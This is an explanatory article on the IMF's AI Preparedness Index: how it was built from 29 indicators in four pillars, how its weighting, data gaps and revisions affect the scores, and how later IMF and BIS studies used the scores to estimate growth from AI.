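# Kristalina Georgieva and the IMF AI Preparedness Index

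## What is the AI Preparedness Index, and why did the IMF create it?

The AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) is a score between 0 and 1 for how ready an economy is to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) devised the index, published it in a paper in January 2024, and released it that June as a public online dashboard covering 174 economies. The score is the average of four pillars: digital infrastructure; human capital (people's education and skills) and labor-market policies; innovation and integration with other economies; and regulation and ethics.

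The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty and advises them on economic policy. Forty-four countries founded it in 1944, and it now has 191 members. The IMF puts its total lending capacity at about $1 trillion. Its managing director heads a staff of about 3,100 and chairs the 25-member Executive Board, which oversees the IMF's daily work. Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has been managing director since October 1, 2019, and began a second term on October 1, 2024, according to her IMF biography. She was previously a member of the European Commission and then chief executive of the World Bank. Georgieva introduced the index to a wide audience and has cited it since, though she did not write the paper behind it.

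### The January 2024 staff paper

The index began as one part of a study of jobs. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and six colleagues, 2024) examined which countries and workers AI would affect most, how easily workers might move to other jobs, and what would happen to inequality and growth. Only the last of its six questions concerned preparedness. The index takes up about three pages near the end, plus a short annex on method.

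The paper is a Staff Discussion Note, which the IMF publishes to invite comment and debate. According to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The index was therefore not originally official IMF policy, and the member countries did not negotiate or approve its contents.

That distinction is easy to miss because the head of the IMF presented the work herself. On January 14, 2024, just before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Georgieva (2024) summarized the findings in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* and described the index as developed by the IMF. Drawing on the index, she advised advanced economies to prioritize AI innovation and integration while building strong regulation, and emerging market and developing economies to invest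 first in digital infrastructure and a digitally competent workforce. The IMF's later documentation, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, ties the index even more closely to the institution by listing the IMF as both compiler and funder.

### Exposure and complementarity

Georgieva opened her case with the paper's estimate that almost 40 percent of employment worldwide is exposed to AI. The share is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging market economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.

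Exposure here means only the degree to which the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do. The measure comes from earlier work by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who compared 10 applications of AI with 52 human abilities and weighted each ability by its importance and complexity in a given occupation. Cazzaniga and colleagues counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, and used employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to work out how many people in each country hold such jobs.

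This method makes exposure a relative measure. The paper's finding that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed means that 60 percent of workers there are in occupations from the upper half of the ranking, not that AI can do 60 percent of their work. Exposure also doesn't measure whether a worker gains or loses, since a tool that overlaps heavily with someone's job might replace that person or make them much more productive.

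To separate those outcomes, the researchers added a second measure, complementarity, developed a few months earlier in the IMF working paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). Complementarity is the likelihood that AI will help a worker in an exposed job rather than replace them. It is based on the skills an occupation needs and the social and physical setting of the work, such as how serious a mistake would be. Some of the measure depends on the researchers' case-by-case judgment about where societies would refuse to let AI act unsupervised.

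Judges are the paper's example of high complementarity. They are highly exposed because AI has become good at analyzing text, but few societies would let it decide court cases unsupervised, so it will probably help judges work faster. Clerical workers are also highly exposed but have much less protection from being replaced. Dishwashers belong to a third group, whose exposure is so low that complementarity hardly matters.

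The annex also combines the two measures into a single number. If θ is an occupation's complementarity and θ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest value for any occupation, then:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ<sub>min</sub>))

An occupation whose complementarity lies 0.2 above the minimum thus has its exposure cut by a fifth. On this adjusted measure clerical occupations come out as the most vulnerable on average, while professionals and managers drop well down. The figures for country groups use a simpler method, which splits the exposed jobs into high and low complementarity at the median:

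| Country group | All exposed jobs | Exposed, low complementarity | Exposed, high complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| Emerging market economies | 40% | 24% | 16% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 18% | 8% |

The middle column explains an apparent discrepancy between the IMF's two launches. In January Georgieva gave the shares of jobs exposed to AI as 60, 40 and 26 percent. In June Melina (2024) wrote in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* that AI could endanger 33, 24 and 18 percent. The estimates had not changed, but Giovanni Melina, who co-wrote the paper, was counting only the exposed jobs with low complementarity and leaving out those in which AI is more likely to help.

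"Endanger" is a strong word for that column. Low complementarity means a greater chance that AI takes over key tasks, which could lower demand for workers and hold down their wages. Georgieva wrote that jobs might disappear only in the most extreme cases. High complementarity doesn't guarantee safety either, since a lawyer who never learns to use the new tools could lose out to one who does. More than two years later, Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, still cited the 40 and 60 percent figures and reported no apparent impact on the job market so far. However, she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found that employers' demand for highly exposed occupations fell by about 10 percent. The 2024 shares are best read as showing where change is likely, not when it will happen or how many jobs will be lost.

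### Less disruption, less to gain

Differences in the jobs people do explain most of the gap in AI exposure between country groups. In the United Kingdom, where almost 70 percent of employment is highly exposed, many people are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks. In India, where the share is 26 percent, most workers are in farming, crafts or low-skilled manual jobs. AI that works with text and data is less useful to these workers and less likely to replace them.

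Cazzaniga and colleagues concluded from this that poorer countries face less immediate disruption from AI but are also less able to gain from it, a contrast the IMF has repeated in its later publications about the index. Poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI could improve, and many lack the internet connections and trained workers needed to use it. If AI makes rich countries more productive but not poor ones, the income gap between them will widen.

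The first half of that contrast assumes, as the authors state, that people in the same occupation do similar tasks everywhere. A later working paper that accounts for each country's own mix of tasks casts doubt on this. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) puts the exposure of workers in low-income countries about 0.8 of a US standard deviation below that in high-income countries. Much of the difference is between workers in the same occupation. For example, an office clerk in a poor country may do less of the computer work that AI can handle. This suggests that the 26 percent figure is too high, which would make the near-term disruption even smaller.

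Newer evidence is less favorable to the IMF paper's account of the potential gains. *Disruption without Dividend* (2026), an ILO working paper, agrees that developing economies are less exposed to automation but finds that their potential for augmentation, where AI assists with part of a job, is comparable to that of advanced economies. The IMF table shows a large gap, 27 percent against 8. If the ILO estimate is more accurate, a shortage of suitable jobs is a smaller part of the problem than the IMF paper implies, and obstacles to using AI are a larger part. That would strengthen the case for measuring those obstacles.

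The prediction of a widening gap between countries is more tentative than the estimates of job shares. The paper includes a model of AI's effects, in which output rises by almost 10 percent if AI complements labor weakly, and by 16 percent if it complements labor strongly and also brings a large gain in productivity. But the model is calibrated to the United Kingdom and leaves out movements of work and money between countries. The paper discusses those movements only through possible cases. For example, AI might replace call centers in emerging markets and bring the work back to rich countries, and capital might follow the higher profits there.

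They also gave reasons why the opposite could happen. Low-income countries took up mobile phones quickly, and AI might spread in the same way. Where trained doctors are scarce, people may welcome AI-backed medical consultations that patients elsewhere would resist. With enough investment, poorer economies might even leap ahead in some sectors. Each country's outcome would depend partly on its preparation, which the index was meant to measure.

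### Adoption and invention

Preparedness was hard to measure because nobody yet knew which institutions an economy needs in order to use AI widely. Cazzaniga and colleagues based the index's four pillars on four broad conditions that research had linked to the spread of earlier technologies between countries: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. They also added indicators that they expected to matter for AI in particular, such as how well a country's laws adapt to digital businesses. The approach assumes that AI will spread roughly as earlier technologies did, which was a reasonable starting point in early 2024.

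They also chose to measure how ready countries are to adopt AI across the economy, rather than to lead in inventing it. Very few countries will ever develop leading AI systems, so measuring readiness to invent would reveal little about the differences between two low-income economies. Almost any country can hope to use AI that others have built. They argued that focusing on adoption makes scores comparable across all economies, including the poorest.

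They presented the choice as an improvement on existing indexes, and named the one from Oxford Insights, a consultancy. The edition they referred to, *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023), scores 181 countries on 39 indicators in three pillars, which are government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The IMF authors claimed at least two advances over such indexes, namely the focus on adoption and the inclusion of policies that help workers through job changes, such as retraining and social protection.

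The second claim is more convincing. It makes sense for a study that warns of displaced workers to assess whether a country can retrain and support them. The first needs some qualification, because the Oxford Insights index is also about adoption. Its stated aim is to score governments on their readiness to use AI in public services, and the 2024 edition still did this, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a university page on the dataset. The IMF index also partly covers invention, since its innovation pillar counts research spending, scientific publications and patents. The clearer difference is that Oxford Insights measures the readiness of governments, while the IMF measures that of whole economies.

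### From 125 economies to 174

The paper's main chart covers 125 economies (32 advanced, 56 emerging market and 37 low-income), the same number Georgieva gave in her January post. The chart plots each economy's score against the share of its workers in highly exposed jobs. A second chart, which compares the pillars with employment in information and communications, covers 142 economies.

On June 25, 2024, Melina introduced a dashboard that raised the total to 174 economies. He described it as a response to requests for access to the index and as a resource for policymakers, researchers and the public. The index's coverage probably grew less than the new total suggests, because an annex to the January paper already lists a sample of 174 economies, and the paper's main chart could show only those with employment data as well as a score.

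Data were sparse for some of the added economies. On December 23, 2024, the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because each had data for less than a quarter of the indicators in at least one pillar. The nine included Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Taiwan and Macao. The revision left 165 economies with an overall score.

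## What does the index measure, and how is a score calculated?

Each score combines 29 indicators that IMF staff took from eight institutions. The IMF lists all of them in its documentation:

| Pillar | Indicators | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users; fixed telephone lines; mobile subscribers; fixed broadband; wireless broadband; cost of internet access; secure internet servers; postal reliability; use of mobile phones for online transactions; online government services | United Nations (UN), International Telecommunication Union, World Bank, Universal Postal Union |
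| Human capital and labor-market policies | Schooling and literacy; public education spending; graduates' skills; digital skills; science and technology graduates; women among those graduates; wage flexibility; link between pay and productivity; worker mobility within the country; retraining and job-matching policies; social protection | UN, World Bank, World Economic Forum, ILO |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending; scientific publications and patents in frontier technologies; credit to the private sector; average tariff; other trade barriers; free movement of capital and people | World Bank, UN Conference on Trade and Development, Fraser Institute |
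| Regulation and ethics | How well the law adapts to digital business models; government effectiveness, and voice and accountability | World Economic Forum, World Bank, UN |

Some of the indicators are only indirectly related to AI. The IMF includes postal reliability because online shopping depends on deliveries, and online shopping produces data for AI and encourages investment in data centers. A reliable postal service also needs good logistics, digital technology and skilled staff. Low tariffs make it easier to obtain AI technology and knowledge from abroad. The IMF includes women's representation among science and technology graduates because it expects a more diverse workforce to be more innovative and to bring other perspectives to AI ethics.

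The case for including fixed telephone lines is weaker. The IMF treats them as a sign of a mature communications network, but a country that went straight to mobile phones may have few fixed lines and still be well connected. The two mobile indicators in the same pillar only partly make up for this.

### Foundational and second-generation preparedness

Cazzaniga and colleagues call the first two pillars, digital infrastructure and human capital, "foundational" because they consider them prerequisites for adopting AI. The other two pillars make up "second-generation" preparedness, which helps an economy get the most from AI. They therefore advise countries with weak foundations to invest there first, since good rules for digital businesses achieve little where few people have internet access or digital skills.

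To support this, they compared each pillar with the share of workers employed in information and communications. In low-income countries, digital infrastructure and human capital were strongly associated with a larger digital sector. In advanced economies, regulation had the strongest correlation, followed by innovation. The pattern fits their argument, but it doesn't show which came first, since a large digital sector can lead to better networks and more trained workers. Jobs in information and communications are also only a rough stand-in for AI adoption.

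The distinction affects the IMF's advice but not the scores, in which all four pillars count equally.

### From raw data to a score

The indicators come in different units, so the IMF first converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalized value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's latest available figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures for any country in the sample. If fixed broadband ranges from 0 to 50 subscriptions per 100 people, a country with 20 gets 20/50, or 0.4. For the cost of internet access, the IMF reverses the scale so that cheaper access earns a higher value. It then averages the indicators within each pillar and averages the four pillars to get the overall score.

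This makes every score relative. A value of 1 on an indicator means that a country has the highest figure in the sample, not that it has everything it needs for AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also sensitive to outliers. If one small territory in the example had 100 broadband subscriptions per 100 people, the score of the country with 20 would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though its own figure had not changed.

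India shows how the pillars add up. Published pillar figures are often contributions to the total, with a maximum of 0.25 each. Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness* gives India's contributions, and multiplying them by four puts them on the full scale:

| Pillar | Contribution (maximum 0.25) | Pillar score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.44 |
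| Human capital and labor-market policies | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| **Overall** | **0.49 (sum)** | **0.49 (average)** |

The total matches the 0.493 that Pierre Mandon, a World Bank economist, obtained from the IMF's data. His *Beyond the AI Divide* (2025) also uses the contributions, which have a maximum of 0.25 per pillar. Others use the full scale, which runs to 1. *AI and the global economy*, an annex by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is one example. Readers therefore need to know which scale a pillar figure uses. India's 0.11 for digital infrastructure would be very low out of 1, but it is a little under half the maximum out of 0.25.

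### How much each indicator counts

Equal weights for the pillars produce very unequal weights for the indicators, because some pillars contain many more of them than others. The IMF doesn't publish weights for individual indicators. The figures below are a calculation from its published list, and assume that each listed line counts once:

| Pillar | Indicators | Share of the overall score per indicator | Perception-based indicators |
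|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Human capital and labor-market policies | 11 | 2.3% | 5 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2% | 1 |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5% | 2 |

On this reading, one World Economic Forum survey question about how well the law adapts to digital business counts five times as much as fixed broadband. A country that rose from the lowest broadband figure in the world to the highest would gain 0.025 on its overall score. The same rise on the legal question would add 0.125, a quarter of India's overall score.

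The exact ratio depends on how the IMF averages the indicators. Its list groups the digital infrastructure indicators under two subheadings, internet access and e-commerce. If the IMF averaged each group first, broadband's share would fall to 1.8 percent and the legal question would count seven times as much as broadband. If it instead treated "government effectiveness" and "voice and accountability" as separate indicators, the legal question would count a little over three times as much. The IMF describes each pillar as a simple average of its indicators, which favors the original calculation over these two alternatives, but the legal question outweighs broadband in all three.

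### Testing the equal weights

Cazzaniga and colleagues recognized that equal weighting could give important components too little weight and minor ones too much, and could hide serious weaknesses. To check their results, they rebuilt the index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights indicators to capture as much of the variation between countries as possible. They applied it within each pillar, rescaled the four results to run from 0 to 1, and added them together. They reported results "indistinguishable" from those of simple averaging.

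This suggests that the weights within the pillars make little difference overall. But the test still counted the four pillars equally, so it couldn't show whether regulation deserves as much weight as digital infrastructure. It also reveals little about the regulation pillar, where individual indicators count most because there are only two. Principal component analysis always gives equal weight to two standardized, positively correlated indicators.

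The close match may also arise because rich countries tend to do well on almost everything the index covers. Mandon compared the scores of 125 economies with a measure of economic complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. That measure alone accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. When indicators move together this closely, many different weightings will give similar results. The index also largely tracks general economic development and measures little that is specific to AI.

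Averaging also lets a high score on one pillar fully offset a low score on another. A country that scores 0.5 on every pillar gets the same overall score, 0.5, as one that scores 0.9 on two and 0.1 on the other two, even if the second country has excellent networks and almost nobody trained to use them. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument that digital infrastructure is of limited use without a skilled workforce. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four pillar scores and takes the fourth root, would leave the first country at 0.5 but give the second 0.3.

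Cazzaniga and colleagues considered a formula in which a high score on one pillar could only partly make up for a low score on another. They objected that strong innovation could then partly offset weak regulation, but with a simple average it can do so completely.

### Opinions and rankings

The IMF labels ten of the 29 indicators as perception-based and an eleventh, free movement of capital and people, as relying on expert judgment. The ten are about a third of the indicators but account for about 46 percent of the score by the calculation above. Six of them are World Economic Forum survey questions, which account for almost a quarter of the score.

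Opinion data may be the best available measure of how well a legal system copes with new kinds of business, since nobody can count this directly. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that perceptions can't distinguish well-run policies from badly run ones. They may do this better than a count of laws would, since people can report how the rules work in practice. The greater difficulty is comparing countries, because people in different places may judge the same conditions by different standards.

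Because some indicators are based on perceptions, the IMF advises treating the scores as "indicative" and using them to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries. This is sensible advice, because if answers to the legal question moved by a tenth of the scale, a country's overall score would change by more than 0.01, which could reverse the order of two countries with similar scores. The IMF's documentation gives no margins of error for judging such gaps.

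A public dashboard of scores still encourages people to compare countries. At Davos in January 2026, Georgieva herself sorted countries into three broad groups by preparedness, and India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, rejected his country's place in the second, according to the Indian news site Storyboard18 (2026). Such grouping is less precise than ranking countries one by one, but it depends on the same differences between scores that the IMF warns against reading too closely.

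A single national score also hides differences within a country. Vota points to the gaps between cities and rural areas, men and women, and rich and poor. A country can have a moderate score while many of its people have no internet access.

### Wages and trade

Some indicators reflect contested views about economic policy. For example, countries score higher if individual firms set wages than if employers and unions bargain centrally. The IMF reasons that flexible wages let firms adjust to AI and offer competitive pay to the workers they need. It concedes in the documentation that centralized bargaining could also bring benefits, such as helping people retrain in their current jobs and protecting their rights at work, but the calculation doesn't account for them. The indicator makes up only about 2.3 percent of the score.

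Three of the six indicators in the innovation pillar measure tariffs, other trade barriers, and the movement of capital and people. They come from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favors free markets, and account for about 12.5 percent of the overall score, as much as five digital infrastructure indicators combined. Openness is relevant to an index of adoption, since most countries will import much of the AI they use, but it is less useful as a measure of innovation. Mandon suggests that the pillar may understate China's position, because a country can have strong domestic innovation while maintaining trade barriers.

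### Electricity, computing power and AI use

The index has no indicator for electricity supply, although AI depends on it. Poor supply may lower some scores indirectly, for example by reducing internet use, but the index can't show that electricity is the cause. The IMF's later work treats power as a separate requirement. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) made sub-Saharan Africa's gains from AI depend on better electricity supply as well as internet access and digital skills, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). In October 2026 Georgieva cited the index on digital infrastructure, then said separately that many economies would need more energy infrastructure.

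The index also doesn't measure computing power. Its closest indicator is secure internet servers per million people, which is a poor guide to whether a country has the chips and data centers that AI needs. Three of the index's original researchers later co-wrote an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), that added a separate factor called access, which covers AI-specific hardware, data centers, data and international partnerships. The paper relied on assumptions about each country's access, however, so the IMF still has no measured access score to use alongside the index.

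The regulation and ethics pillar measures how well a country's laws adapt to digital business in general, how effective its government is, and how far citizens have a say in government and can hold it to account. Despite the pillar's name, none of its indicators covers AI law or AI ethics. Vota's discussion of the pillar includes the finding that 48 percent of countries scored zero on national AI policies. But no indicator in the index measures such policies, so passing an AI law would not directly change a country's score.

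The index measures only the conditions for adopting AI, not how many people or firms use it. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether countries with high scores go on to use AI more. If the score included current use, that test would be partly circular.

### Corrections and missing data

The IMF has publicly corrected the index's documentation or data at least twice. On March 1, 2024, it renamed one regulation indicator in the January paper from "Overall governance" to "Government effectiveness." In its editor's note, the IMF mentioned a correction to the table but no change to the scores. The label still matters because the indicator makes up about an eighth of the index. In later documentation, the IMF describes it more fully as government effectiveness together with voice and accountability.

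The more substantial December 2024 revision withdrew nine economies' overall scores for lack of data. Seven lost their innovation score: Afghanistan, Macao, the Maldives, Puerto Rico, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan and Uzbekistan. Somalia lost its human capital score and Taiwan its digital infrastructure score. The innovation and integration pillar has only six listed indicators, so an economy with data for less than a quarter of them has data for just one, and the IMF had apparently been scoring each of the seven on that single figure.

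Taiwan has no score, probably because the UN supplies six of the ten digital infrastructure indicators and Taiwan is not a UN member. The missing score doesn't mean that its networks are poor.

The withdrawn scores still appear in published work. Mandon's paper, published in February 2025, lists Taiwan at 0.669, Uzbekistan at 0.346 and Afghanistan at 0.133. According to the World Bank's page for the paper's data, the scores came from the IMF in November 2024, a month before the revision. The new rule is fairly lenient, since an economy can keep its innovation score with data for only two of the six indicators.

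### The 2023 scores

The IMF describes the index as annual, but its scores are for 2023, and the IMF does not appear to have published a later set by December 2026. The 2024 revision removed some scores and left the rest unchanged. In an annex, Aldasoro and colleagues compare the 2023 scores with economic data up to the end of 2025. Storyboard18 called the index "newly created" in January 2026, when its scores were more than two years old.

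Some of the underlying data are older still, because the IMF used the latest year available for each indicator. For five of the six World Economic Forum questions, including the one on legal adaptability, its documentation links to data for 2017 to 2019. If the IMF used those figures, about an eighth of each country's score reflects opinions about the law that predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

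The index has only one set of scores, so nobody can use it to tell whether a country has become better prepared. To make a second set comparable, the IMF would need to keep the same minimum and maximum for each indicator. Otherwise, India's score could fall just because another country had raised the maximum for broadband.

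## Which countries score high and low, and do the scores predict who gains from AI?

Rich economies score highest on the index and poor ones lowest. In Cerutti and colleagues' list of 75 economies, which includes every G20 country, Singapore scores 0.80, Denmark 0.78, and the United States and the Netherlands 0.77. At the low end, Bangladesh scores 0.38, Nigeria 0.34, and Laos and Myanmar 0.33. China scores 0.64, well above most emerging markets. Some reports, including *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* from the Indian government portal IndiaAI, give China 0.63, probably because of rounding.

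The averages below are calculated from the same list, with each pillar on the full scale from 0 to 1. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Saudi Arabia count as emerging markets.

| Country group | Economies | Overall | Digital infrastructure | Human capital and labor-market policies | Innovation and economic integration | Regulation and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 36 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
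| Emerging market | 31 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Low-income | 8 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The list leaves out many small and poor economies, so the two lower rows probably overstate their groups' scores. Cerutti and colleagues put the average for advanced economies at more than double that for low-income countries, a slightly wider gap than the table shows.

Advanced economies score about 0.4 higher than low-income countries on both regulation and digital infrastructure, and less than 0.3 higher on the other two pillars. Their gap with emerging markets is also largest on regulation. This is a weakness in the index because regulation is the pillar with the least data.

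Cerutti and colleagues single out skills and digital infrastructure as the large gaps between the United States and low-income countries. But in their own figures, human capital has the smallest gap of the index's four dimensions, at about 0.32, compared with 0.45 for infrastructure and 0.54 for regulation. The advice to invest in skills first must therefore rest on the argument that skills are a precondition for using AI, not on the size of the gap.

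The income groups overlap. China and Malaysia (0.63) outscore Italy (0.62), Slovakia (0.59), Greece and Croatia (both 0.58). Poland (0.60) and Chile (0.59) also outscore Greece and Croatia. Senegal, a low-income country, scores 0.40, slightly more than Egypt and Pakistan. Scores on individual pillars vary even more. China equals the United States on digital infrastructure, at about 0.76, but scores 0.60 on regulation, compared with 0.88 for the United States.

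### Correlations with digital employment

A high score matters only if well-prepared countries later gain more from AI. The first evidence came from the 2024 paper, which compared countries' pillar scores with their employment in information and communications. Florence Jaumotte, a co-author, presented the 12 correlations in March 2024, one for each pillar in each country group. They range from 0.12 to 0.63. Squaring them shows that a single pillar accounts for 1 to 40 percent of the differences in digital employment within a group.

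Cazzaniga and colleagues used the order of these correlations to support different priorities for rich and poor countries. For advanced economies, the correlations differ very little. Their ranking of regulation first and innovation second fits the published numbers only if all four correlations lie between about 0.35 and 0.43. With 35 countries, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one from about 0.1 to 0.65, so the data can't show that regulation matters more than broadband in rich countries.

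National income could also explain much of the pattern, because richer countries tend to have both higher scores and more programmers. Comparing countries within each of the three groups removes some of this effect, but incomes still vary widely within the emerging market group, which includes both Pakistan and Chile.

### A model that assumes preparedness matters

The IMF's estimates of future gains come from Cerutti and colleagues, who fed the scores into a model of the world economy. They began with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Earlier IMF simulations for the United Kingdom had AI raising it by 1.3 percent in a cautious case and 3.4 percent in an optimistic one over ten years. Cerutti and colleagues scaled those figures for each region:

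regional productivity gain = benchmark gain × (regional preparedness × regional exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × regional access

Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. Access is set at 1 for every country in the main scenario, so it has no effect there. For the United States, the formula gives a productivity gain of 1.5 or 4.3 percent. Outside estimates range from 0.7 percent, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to a median of 6.8 percent, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

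The researchers then divided each region's gain among three parts of its economy according to exposure. In the United States, exposure is 0.85 in the most AI-intensive industries, such as finance and computing, 0.67 in services that are not traded internationally, and 0.43 in other traded industries, such as farming and most manufacturing. The low-income figures are 0.72, 0.47 and 0.17. Finally, the model worked out how investment, trade, prices and interest rates would respond. The results after ten years are:

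| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, optimistic case | GDP gain, cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, including Russia and Central Asia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
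| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| World | – | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures for the United States, 5.6 and 1.9 percent. These are total increases in GDP over the decade, so even the optimistic 5.6 percent adds only about half a percentage point to growth each year.

Gains rise with preparedness all the way up the table because the researchers' formula makes a region's productivity gain proportional to its score. A region as exposed as the United States but with a score of 0.35 would get 45 percent of the American gain, however well or badly its firms used AI. The model estimates how unequal the gains would be if preparedness worked this way, but it does not test that assumption.

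The way IMF staff built the index also makes the proportional rule hard to justify. Zero on each indicator is the lowest figure in the sample, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean twice as much preparedness as 0.35. Taken literally, the formula implies that a country ranked last on every indicator would get no productivity gain from AI. A different zero point would change the ratios between countries' scores, and therefore the estimated gains.

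Factors other than preparedness also affect the gains in the model. China's score is 0.14 above those of the two emerging market groups, but its GDP gain is only slightly larger because many of its workers have manufacturing jobs with low exposure to AI. The researchers note that this estimate may understate China's prospects if AI makes factory robots more productive. Low-income countries get less than half the US productivity gain but half the US GDP gain, presumably because trade and investment spread some of the benefits.

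Two further scenarios, both using the optimistic case, change one input at a time. In the first, emerging and low-income economies match the score of the best-prepared country in their group. The Asian group rises from 0.50 to 0.63, the other emerging group from 0.50 to 0.59, and low-income countries from 0.38 (given as 0.35 elsewhere in the paper) to 0.48. This raises their productivity gains by roughly a fifth to a quarter, but large differences between regions remain and world GDP rises only marginally.

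The second scenario cuts access from 1 to 0.5 in low-income countries and in all emerging markets except China, to simulate export controls that leave them short of advanced chips and data. Their GDP gains fall by about 1 percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries because they had more to gain.

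Restricted access therefore does more harm in the model than better preparation does good. But the researchers chose the size of both changes and assumed the 0.5, so a government can't use the comparison to decide whether to spend on chips or schools.

### A test on 56 economies

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the industries best suited to AI grew faster in countries with higher scores. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published their paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, in December 2025. The researchers adapted a method that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales used in 1998 to examine whether industries that depend on outside finance grow faster in countries with developed financial markets.

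The data cover 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced. For each industry in each country, the researchers took the growth of real value added, meaning output minus the cost of inputs and adjusted for inflation, between 2022 and 2023. They gave every industry an exposure score based on American data. Finance, education and information scored highest, and agriculture, transport and construction lowest. They then estimated:

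industry growth = β × (country's preparedness × industry's exposure) + γ × (industry's share of the economy in 2022) + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect controls for anything that helped or hurt all of a country's industries alike, such as a recession. The industry effect controls for worldwide booms and slumps in one industry. β then measures whether the growth gap between highly exposed and less exposed industries was wider in better-prepared countries.

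The estimate of β was 3.04, with a standard error of 1.39, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. To illustrate the size of this estimate, Gambacorta and colleagues compared an industry near the top of the exposure ranking (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th). When a country's preparedness was one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between the two industries was about 2 percentage points wider. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points.

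The result hardly changed after accounting for industrial robots, which could also have made some industries grow faster than others. Testing each pillar separately gave estimates from 2.5 for human capital to 3.1 for regulation, too close together to show which pillar matters most. These estimates don't support the IMF's distinction between foundational and second-generation preparedness, though the test wasn't designed to examine it.

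This is better evidence than the IMF's own correlations because it compares industries within the same country. But it covers only one year of growth, the first after ChatGPT's release, which is a serious weakness. In an April 2023 McKinsey survey, only a third of responding companies said they regularly used generative AI in any part of their business. An effect of 2 percentage points in one year is surprisingly large for a technology that most companies had hardly begun to use.

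Something else may have helped finance and information grow faster in well-prepared countries that year. Economies were still recovering from the pandemic, and interest rates had risen sharply. The country and industry effects can't remove a shock that favored particular industries in rich countries. The paper doesn't report running the same test on years before ChatGPT, when an effect of generative AI should disappear. It also has no data on AI use, and it assumes that an industry's exposure is the same in Cambodia as in the United States.

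Adding the combination of preparedness and exposure also only slightly increases how much of the variation in industry growth the model explains, from 15.7 to 16.0 percent.

### Why the BIS growth estimates favor rich countries

Gambacorta and colleagues then estimated AI's effect on the growth of whole economies. On average, it raised growth in advanced economies by 0.6 percentage points more than in Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect. In emerging and developing economies, it raised growth by about 0.4 points more than in Cambodia, or 0.45 in *Who benefits from generative AI*, a summary by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues. They concluded that many emerging economies would still grow faster than rich ones but might catch up more slowly.

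These figures come from a calculation that raises preparedness by the same amount in every country, then weights the predicted effect on each industry by that industry's share of the economy. Differences between countries therefore come from their mix of industries, not their current scores. Luxembourg and Hong Kong rank highest because they have large financial sectors. Norway ranks low, despite a score of 0.71, because it has a large mining sector, which includes oil and gas.

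The BIS paper also counts Hong Kong and Singapore as emerging economies, which raises that group's average. In a later annex, Aldasoro and colleagues updated the averages to 0.42 points for advanced economies and 0.24 for emerging ones, leaving out four developing countries. They too attribute the stronger effect in advanced economies largely to those countries' industries.

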